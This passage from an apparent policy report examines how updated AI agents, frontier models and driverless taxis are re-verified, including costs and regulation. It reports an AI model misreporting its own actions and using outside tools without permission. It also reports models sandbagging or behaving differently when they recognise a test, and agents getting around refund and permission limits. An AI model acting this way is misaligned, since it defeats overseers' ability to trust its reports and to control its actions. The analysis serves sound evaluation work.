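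Next, the agent can work on real invoices while a clerk approves every payment. If the clerk checks 500 payments and finds no errors, up to 0.6% could still be wrong (at 95% confidence). With 2,000 invoices a month, that could mean up to 12 wrong payments a month. The clerk may also miss errors, especially after 400 correct payments in a row, so the shop should slip in a few invoices with known mistakes.

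Running the agent silently, as hospitals do with their prediction models, works well for a single decision but less well for a long task, because each step depends on the results of earlier ones. If the agent writes a message asking a supplier for a missing order number and nobody sends it, the agent has no reply to continue from.

### When developers promise to evaluate again

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) set out when each company will assess its models again. These rules mostly concern severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets legal requirements, including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, but OpenAI (2026) calls the *Preparedness Framework*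 the foundation of its approach.

| Rules | What leads to a new assessment | Regular check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Public release of a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed; or an internal model with significantly greater risks of certain kinds, within 30 days of that finding | Risk report every three to six months |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | New frontier models; agents that substantially extend what AI can do; changed conditions of use that make an old report inapplicable; minor updates with unexpectedly large gains in ability | None at a fixed interval |
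| EU code, as OpenAI applies it | Reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example after further training, new integrations or a serious incident | Every six months for the most capable models, a decision on whether to update the report |

Both OpenAI documents cover changes of site as well as version. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may have to reassess an unchanged model if it publishes the weights or lets customers retrain the model. But OpenAI can't know every customer's tools and permissions, so the shop still has to test its own accounts agent.

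The rule on minor updates is partly circular, because a company has to test an update to find out whether the model's abilities have grown unexpectedly. OpenAI's newer document partly addresses this by providing for lighter tests when the company releases an updated model, though it says only that the company "may" run them. It also treats the six-monthly update as unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. These exceptions would avoid a lot of useless paperwork, but the company is the first to judge whether each one applies.

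Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements from later training. The interval had been three months, and Anthropic (2026) reports that one round of tests finished three days late and that it extended the interval to avoid rushed work. The current policy replaces these thresholds with the word "significantly". Outsiders could check a date or a number more easily, but a fourfold increase in computation may be a poor measure of how much the risk has changed.

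The consequences of an assessment have also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. The current version commits Anthropic to delaying in only two situations, both defined partly by what its competitors are doing. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in others.

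The two failures of 2025 probably met none of these triggers, because flattery and misrouted requests don't make a model much better at designing weapons. The EU AI Act's separate rule on "substantial modification" applies to high-risk systems, so it wouldn't cover most chatbot updates either. It is therefore mostly up to developers, through their own release processes, and customers to check that an updated model still does ordinary work properly.

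### A release that alignment tests stopped

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Reuters carried the news the same day under a headline that CNA also used, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

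The Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) describes a regression in the engineering sense. The new model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it did worse than its predecessor on two measures of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. It was less reliable at telling users what it had and hadn't done, and it was more likely to act without permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

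A single overall score could have hidden both problems, because gains in ability could have offset them. OpenAI found them by comparing each measure with the previous version's result, and acted before any customer used the model. This is consistent with its May 2025 promise to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. An outsider would need both models' scores and the number of runs to judge how large the regression was, or whether a smaller one would have passed.

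Inaccurate reports also affect testing. If the agent reports a refund it never issued and the grader accepts the report, a failed run counts as a success. The team has to check the payment system rather than rely on the agent's report.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". OpenAI uses the term "sandbagging" for a model's ability and tendency to respond to an evaluation significantly differently from how it performs in real conditions.

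Running more tests doesn't correct for an agent behaving differently when it recognises a test, because extra runs reduce only random error. Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in one real task in 100, but in only one in 10,000 tasks that it recognises as tests. After 30,000 such tests, the team would have seen about three cases, and its estimate of the rate in real tasks would be about a hundred times too low.

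Comparisons between versions can also mislead. Suppose both versions misbehave in 2% of the tests they don't recognise as tests, and never in the ones they do recognise. If the old version recognises 20% of tests and the new one 80%, their measured rates of misbehaviour are 1.6% and 0.4%. The new version looks four times as safe, although it behaves the same in real use.

OpenAI plans to respond to sandbagging by finding ways to draw out the model's full ability, or by assuming a cautious upper limit on it. That works for assessing a model's abilities. To predict its behaviour, a team can build tests from real tasks, so that the model is less likely to recognise them as tests, and compare the results with monitored use. If an agent exceeds its permissions five times as often in service as in the tests, the tests are not a good guide to its behaviour in service. Serious misbehaviour may be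 too rare for this comparison, or the agent may hide it from the monitor as well.

### Cheaper runs and looser limits

Agents are much easier to rerun than cars. If a task takes ten minutes, 50 copies of an agent can finish 431 runs in about an hour and a half. A test copy of an accounts system can also be very close to the real one, whereas a simulated street differs from a real street in many ways. Rare faults also appear sooner in service. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in 2025. If each had one conversation a week, a fault that occurs once in a million conversations would appear about 500 times a week. Among 1% of the users it would appear about five times, though someone would still have to notice that those conversations had gone wrong.

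An agent's operating conditions are much harder to limit than a car's. A car can detect rain with a sensor, but no equivalent exists for the requests that people type. For example, "Tidy up the customer database" could mean correcting some postcodes or deleting thousands of records.

An agent can also leave the tested conditions through its own actions. If it can write and run programs, it may build a tool that no tester has seen, or find a password in a file and log in to another system. It then has tools or permissions partway through a task that it didn't have during testing. GPT-6.1 Astra's use of outside services without permission is a mild version of this.

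The most reliable limits are therefore those enforced outside the model. If the shop's payment system refuses any refund above £100, the limit holds for every version of the agent, and the shop has to verify it again only when the payment system changes. Such limits still need testing against repeated or combined actions. An agent could bypass the refund limit by issuing ten refunds of £100, and an agent allowed to read files and send emails could email a confidential file to a stranger without exceeding either permission.

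## What repeated verification costs, and who pays

A shop can rerun its refund agent hundreds of times in an afternoon for little more than the cost of computing. A driverless taxi company also has to pay for people in cars, months of preparation in each city, outside reviewers and time spent waiting for permission. Some of these costs recur with every release, and others only with each new city.

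### The parts of the bill

Suppose a test supervisor costs $40 an hour, a computer that runs simulations $2 an hour, and an outside auditor $2,000 a day. The main expenses might then look like this:

| Cost | What the company buys | Price | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised driving | 20,000 miles at 20 miles an hour | $40,000 | Every version in every city |
| Simulation | 13,000 scenarios, each run ten times for five minutes | $22,000 | Every version |
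| Local data, maps and trial driving | 30 cars for 16 hours a day over 300 days | $5.8 million | Every new city |
| Outside audit | Five auditors for 60 working days | $600,000 | Every audit |
| Waiting for approval | 100 idle cars for six weeks, at $50 per car per day | $210,000 | Every approval |

The prices are assumptions, but the 300 days match Metzger's account of Waymo's ten months in Denver, and the 60 working days match Edge Case's three-month audit of Aurora. With monthly releases, two or three newer versions would come out during an audit that long.

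At these prices, a supervised mile costs $2 in wages, and a simulated mile costs 10 cents if the simulation runs at the speed of real traffic. Simulation can still cost more in total. In Koopman and Wagner's hypothetical test programme, the 10 million road miles would cost $20 million and the 10 billion simulated miles would cost $1 billion.

Repeating the full statistical demonstration for each version would cost far more. Driving the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation under supervision would cost $550 million in wages, or $6.6 billion a year with monthly releases. Koopman and Wagner say that collecting full-scale road evidence again before every update is likely "unaffordable." Any cheaper approach has to reuse some earlier results.

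### Fourteen cities and twelve releases

Waymo serves 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). A company with that many sites and 12 releases a year has 14 × 12 = 168 combinations of site and version. If it drives 20,000 supervised miles for each combination, it drives 3.36 million miles a year, at a cost of $6.7 million. A large company could afford that, but time is a tighter limit. A hundred test cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would need almost 19 days to cover all 14 cities for each monthly release.

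Most of those miles would test the same things 14 times. Let S be the number of cities, V the number of versions, C the miles that test what all the cities have in common, and L the miles that test what is peculiar to one city. Testing every combination separately takes

S × V × (C + L)

miles. If the company runs the common tests only once per version, it needs

V × C + S × V × L

If C is 19,000 miles and L is 1,000, the total falls from 3.36 million miles to 396,000, an 88% reduction. The local share of the miles grows with the number of cities, from 42% with 14 cities to 84% with 100, so a company that keeps expanding has the most to gain from keeping its local tests short.

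The saving depends on the assumption that a version passing the common tests will do equally well in every city, except perhaps in situations the local tests cover. Retraining can make that assumption false. A new version might detect pedestrians better on average but have trouble with the low sun on one city's east–west streets, a situation nobody had thought to include in the local tests.

Suppose a new fault of this kind appears in 2% of the combinations and occurs about once in 5,000 miles. The company would have three or four such faults a year. Testing for 1,000 local miles would have an 82% chance of missing each one, so two or three a year would reach passengers.

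The company can check the assumption by running the full 20,000 miles in one randomly chosen city for each release. This brings the total to 624,000 miles, still 81% less than testing every combination. The evidence is weak at first but builds up over the years. If the full runs find no fault in a year that the shorter programme missed, up to 22% of combinations could still contain one (at 95% confidence), even if the full programme always finds such faults. A single missed fault would show that the local tests are too short.

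### What delay costs

Delaying cars for verification also harms the public if they are safer than human drivers. Jeff Farrah heads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, whose members include Waymo, Zoox and Aurora. In his Senate testimony, *Hit the Road, Mac*, Farrah (2026) cites the association's estimate that Waymo's cars saved San Francisco $71 million in safety-related costs over 29.88 million miles, or about $2.38 a mile. The cars had 0.87 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 8.04 for human drivers.

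At that rate, keeping 100 cars that would each have driven 150 miles a day off the road for six weeks costs the public $1.5 million and results in four to five injury crashes that the cars would have prevented. The $1.5 million is about seven times what the idle cars are assumed to cost the company. The estimate is probably high for most places, since Waymo's record across all its cities implies about two crashes prevented over the same distance. It also assumes that every taxi mile replaces a mile driven by a human, but some miles are driven without a passenger and some trips would otherwise have been made by tram.

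Delay matters most when the update is a safety fix. Suppose a fault causes one injury crash per million miles in a fleet that drives 3 million miles a week. An extra week of testing then means three more crashes. Suppose also that the test has a 10% chance of revealing that the fix is itself faulty. If the faulty fix would have caused 20 crashes before anyone noticed, the extra week prevents two crashes on average and is not worth it. If it would have caused 40, the extra week prevents four on average, which justifies the delay. The company can often avoid this choice by keeping the cars away from the conditions that trigger the fault while it tests, but it then loses business, and some passengers will travel with human drivers instead.

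The best-known estimate of the lives lost by delaying self-driving cars is from 2017, when Nidhi Kalra and David Groves at RAND modelled American road deaths in 500 possible futures. In one, self-driving cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. They are about 90% safer by 2035, drive 80% of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, the cars go on sale only in 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People adopt them faster, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all 500 futures, and in the short term in most of them.

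No such car went on sale in 2020, so the figures no longer work as a forecast. The difference of 520,000 lives works out at about 500 for each week of delay, but that rate doesn't apply to a review of a single release. The model delays the whole industry by 20 years, while a six-week review holds back one company's improvement over its own previous version. Besides assuming that cars improve with mileage, the model assumes that everyone knows exactly how safe the cars are when they go on sale, as Koopman and Wagner point out. Verification is needed because nobody knows this. Kalra's husband was a co-founder of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, though RAND states that neither he nor his employers influenced the report.

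Kalra herself warned that a backlash that stopped the industry might lead to the most deaths of all, and thought the right time for release was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. The risk of a backlash matters for shorter delays too. If skipping a six-week review raises the chance of a two-year shutdown by 5 percentage points, the company gains six weeks of service but loses 5.2 on average. At 6 percentage points, it loses more than it gains. California's freeway ban shows that this risk is real.

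Trust may also grow with experience. Farrah cites a J.D. Power survey in which 77% of people who had ridden in a driverless car were comfortable with tests on public roads, compared with 35% of non-riders in the same cities. Part of that gap must exist because people who already trusted the cars were more willing to ride in them.

### National rules and local control

Companies mostly want one set of national rules. Farrah notes that 26 states have their own laws on deploying driverless vehicles and argues that only the federal government can set uniform rules for how vehicles are built and perform. Tesla's head of vehicle engineering also urged Congress to create a federal framework, according to the trucking magazine Land Line. Senator Ted Cruz said in his opening statement that inconsistent state laws have slowed adoption (Senate Commerce Committee, *Chairman Cruz*). Under the industry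 association's proposal, however, each manufacturer would write a safety case, show it to the federal regulator on request, and keep certifying its own vehicles, which is not quite national approval.

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 follows this approach. Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the bill would stop states and cities from banning driverless cars, even partially, if the manufacturer has a safety case. A House panel advanced it 12 to 11 in February. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Debbie Dingell, who had helped write the bill, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it. Opponents objected to the limits on state power and to weak data-reporting requirements. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety complained that manufacturers would not have to routinely submit their safety cases. In his written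 testimony, Brooks (2026) also objected to the "elimination of accountability to state and local governments".

By summer the bill had stalled. The House committee that wrote the main transport package left the bill out. The package does include a similar safety-case rule for driverless trucks, and it would let a federal agency override stricter state laws on those trucks. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* judged a law on passenger cars unlikely in the current session.

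In July, federal transport secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme with "preemptive authority" over state laws, according to Holland & Knight (2026). But the national strategy that his department published on 3 September leaves the existing division of powers unchanged, according to *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026). The department also plans to propose minimum standards for driving competence, and its coming voluntary guidance should cover software updates.

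On 14 September, two weeks after Waymo opened in San Diego, the city council unanimously urged California to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). Local transport officials repeated the demand in November, after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station (Murga, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, 2026).

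Both sides accept the long-standing division in which Washington regulates how vehicles are designed and built, and states and local governments control how they operate on the road. *State, Territory, and Local Governments Urge Congress to Preserve Roadway Authority*, a joint statement by the National Governors Association and groups representing mayors, counties and state officials, argues for keeping it. The division worked while the manufacturer made the brakes and a licensed person decided when to use them. In a driverless car, the rule for stopping behind a school bus is part of the product, so it falls under both federal and state authority.

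Splitting the reviews in the same way as the tests would help. A national body could review each version once, and each city could review the local part when service begins. For one company, that would mean 12 national reviews and 14 local ones instead of 168. A city would repeat its review only if its part of the safety case changed, for example because of a new tram line. The split has the same weakness as the shared tests, so cities would also need the power to suspend service quickly.

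The more reviews regulators must do, the more specialists they need. Suppose a review takes one specialist two weeks and ten companies each have 168 combinations. The regulator would need about 73 specialists to review them all, but only five to review each version once. Farrah supports more money for the federal regulators. The Eno Center for Transportation describes a three-year, $5 million consortium that the government announced in July to develop performance standards. Shared standards could spare each regulator from inventing its own tests, but the safety group Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety said the consortium should not replace binding federal rules.

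Small firms have the strongest financial reason to want shared tests and a single rulebook. With the shorter programme, Waymo's supervised miles would cost $792,000 a year, or about $180 for each of its 4,488 cars. A start-up with 50 cars in one city would still need 20,000 miles per release, costing $480,000 a year, or $9,600 per car. That is more than the current revenue of a Chinese robotaxi, which is up to $9,000 a year according to a Goldman Sachs estimate that Farrah cites. A start-up could release less often, but then it would fix its faults more slowly.

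### Costs for everyone else

A company that skips a test saves the full price of the test, but other people bear much of the cost if the car then fails. If a stalled car delays 100 people for ten minutes, their lost time is worth about $330 at $20 an hour. A $20,000 test that prevented 100 such jams would save the public about $33,000 but might save the company nothing.

Schools and emergency services also do some of the work, as Austin's school district did when it reviewed its bus recordings and hosted Waymo's test. In July 2026 the federal regulator told developers to improve how their cars interact with first responders. That month Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill that would make the regulator set minimum standards for these interactions. *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) describes the bill as a response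 to Waymo's recent incidents. San Francisco's leaders supported it, according to *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). Wages are a poor measure of the harm from delaying a fire crew, because a two-minute delay wastes only a few dollars in wages but could lead to the death of someone in a burning building.

A tax could pay for some of the local work. Under a bill in Washington, DC, driverless taxi companies would pay a tax on every mile they drive, which would fund public transport and support for displaced workers. The Eno Center for Transportation reports that companies generally supported the bill but worried about its tax and its limits on fleet size. If 200 cars each drove 150 miles a day, a tax of 5 cents a mile would raise about $550,000 a year, enough to employ several people to check local test results.

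A mileage tax charges careful and careless companies the same rate. A fee for each blocked fire engine or illegal pass of a school bus would give companies a reason to test more, but only if someone other than the company counts the incidents, since a company that pays per incident gains by reporting fewer. At the House hearing in January, Representative Lori Trahan asked for more data on unexpected stops and how they affect first responders. The same data would be needed to charge a fee.
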